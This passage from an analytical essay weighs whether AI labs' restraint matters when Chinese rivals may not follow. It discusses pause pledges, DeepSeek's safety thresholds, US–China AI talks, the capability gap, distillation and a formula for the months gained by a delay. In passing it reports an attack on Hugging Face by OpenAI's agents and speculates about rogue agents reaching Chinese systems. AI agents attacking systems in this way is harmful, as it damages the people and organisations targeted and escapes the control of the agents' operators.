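Ma Jihua's view implies a different set of payoffs. If racing while the other lab pauses is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is better whatever the other lab does, and a conditional pledge is useless. Amodei evidently thinks that companies' payoffs are closer to the first set, or that pressure from staff and customers can move them there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says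 other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This pressure probably works best between labs that compete for the same employees, and few people are probably choosing between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

Safety policies can make the problem worse. DeepSeek's December policy applies its strictest tier only when a model matches the leading closed models. Each stronger American release raises that threshold, so DeepSeek can publish a more capable model without the strictest checks. That model then shrinks the American lead, which makes any pledge to pause that depends on a lead less likely to apply. DeepSeek and an American lab could both follow their own rules while open-weight models became steadily more capable.

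Politicians reason the same way. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

Anthropic's six-week delay did not depend on what anyone else did, so it is a better test of leading by example than any conditional pledge. Tech Trenches objects that the company still decides when the pause ends. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes the more fundamental argument that Anthropic can lead on safety in this way only by also racing towards superintelligence, which induces others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks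 the company's record justifies the strategy overall.

### The US–China dialogue

If two labs are each waiting for the other, reliable information about each other might raise both above the threshold. As a first step, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel might be useful after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, if rogue agents reached Chinese systems and Beijing suspected that Washington had sent them.

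But public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. What counts as an incident is also unclear.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be directly relevant to the norm because shared methods would let each side understand the other's results. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called at the meeting for more coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the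 Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The other accounts of the summit don't mention this, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Nothing published so far obliges a lab in either country to delay a model. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the restriction. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

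### How far behind are Chinese models?

The "someone else" argument holds only if a rival would not copy the restraint and could soon build the same system.

Recent estimates of the gap range from about four months to a year. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to 12 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. The gap may be smaller in cyber capabilities, where CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Qi cites a Stanford report that found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, but this difference in performance can't be converted into months. On a test where every leading model does well, a small difference in scores may take a good deal of work to close.

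Mythos is a more direct test. Anthropic began holding it back in February. When CAISI tested how well models could build attacks on Chrome, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another American model, scored between the two and came closest to Mythos Preview of the models tested. GLM-5.3 followed in August and was still well behind Mythos, so Zhipu had not built an equivalent half a year after Anthropic began holding Mythos back.

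American technology may partly explain how quickly Chinese labs follow. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* summarises a paper in which Anthropic argues that Chinese labs remain close because they get American computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and because they distil American models, using thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told the US Senate that China meaningfully lagged in computing power but not in the other two critical resources, energy and talent.

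Anthropic stands to benefit from this account because it wants tighter export controls and sells the models that others allegedly copy. People's Daily replied that American companies extensively distil Chinese models too, and accused Washington of double standards. There is little independent evidence, though DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3's training data included answers from OpenAI's models. There is no reliable public estimate of how much longer Chinese labs would take without American models to learn from.

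Distillation changes the value of restraint, because a developer can't train on the outputs of a model it can't reach. A US lab that limits a model to a few vetted users keeps it from attackers and also from rivals who would distill it. Releasing a model widely may shorten the lag that opponents of restraint cite.

### Does the conclusion follow?

A rough formula helps to separate the rival's conduct from its ability. Let d be the number of months for which a lab holds back a dangerous system, L the number of months until the nearest rival would release an equivalent, and δ the extra time that the rival needs because it can't learn from the withheld system. The world then gains

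G = min(d, L + δ)

months before the danger is generally available. The formula already assumes that the rival ignores the lab's example completely.

If a lab delays a release by six weeks, d is about 1.4 months. When its only rivals are Chinese labs at least four months behind, the lab gains the full six weeks even if none of them delays too. It gains almost no time if an American rival is ready to release the same thing next week. If the lab never releases it, the gain is L + δ, which for Chinese rivals is probably between four months and a little over a year.

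The evidence from China thus supports the premise that rivals won't follow, at least so far, but restraint would be pointless only if L + δ were also close to zero. In 2026, that was a more realistic description of competition between American labs than of competition with China. Amodei's proposal for labs in democratic countries to coordinate is aimed at this problem, and it could achieve something without Chinese participation.

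The argument is stronger against permanent refusal. Once a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, withholding no longer protects anyone, and the delay has helped only as far as defenders made use of it. Restraint can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it turned to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted US models had proved less useful for the work, according to CNA. In that case, a Chinese developer supplied what the American labs withheld, and it helped the defender.

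Each delay also uses up part of the US lead. If the gap is eight months and Chinese labs keep their pace, five six-week delays by all the leading US labs would shorten it by nearly seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats this as less of a concern, and estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. If that advantage matters as much as the post assumes, US labs would regain part of the lead. Amodei wants export controls to protect the lead in the meantime. The controls may well give US labs more time, but Chinese state media found them the easiest part of his plan to attack, and they probably make it harder for a Chinese lab to be seen following Anthropic's example.
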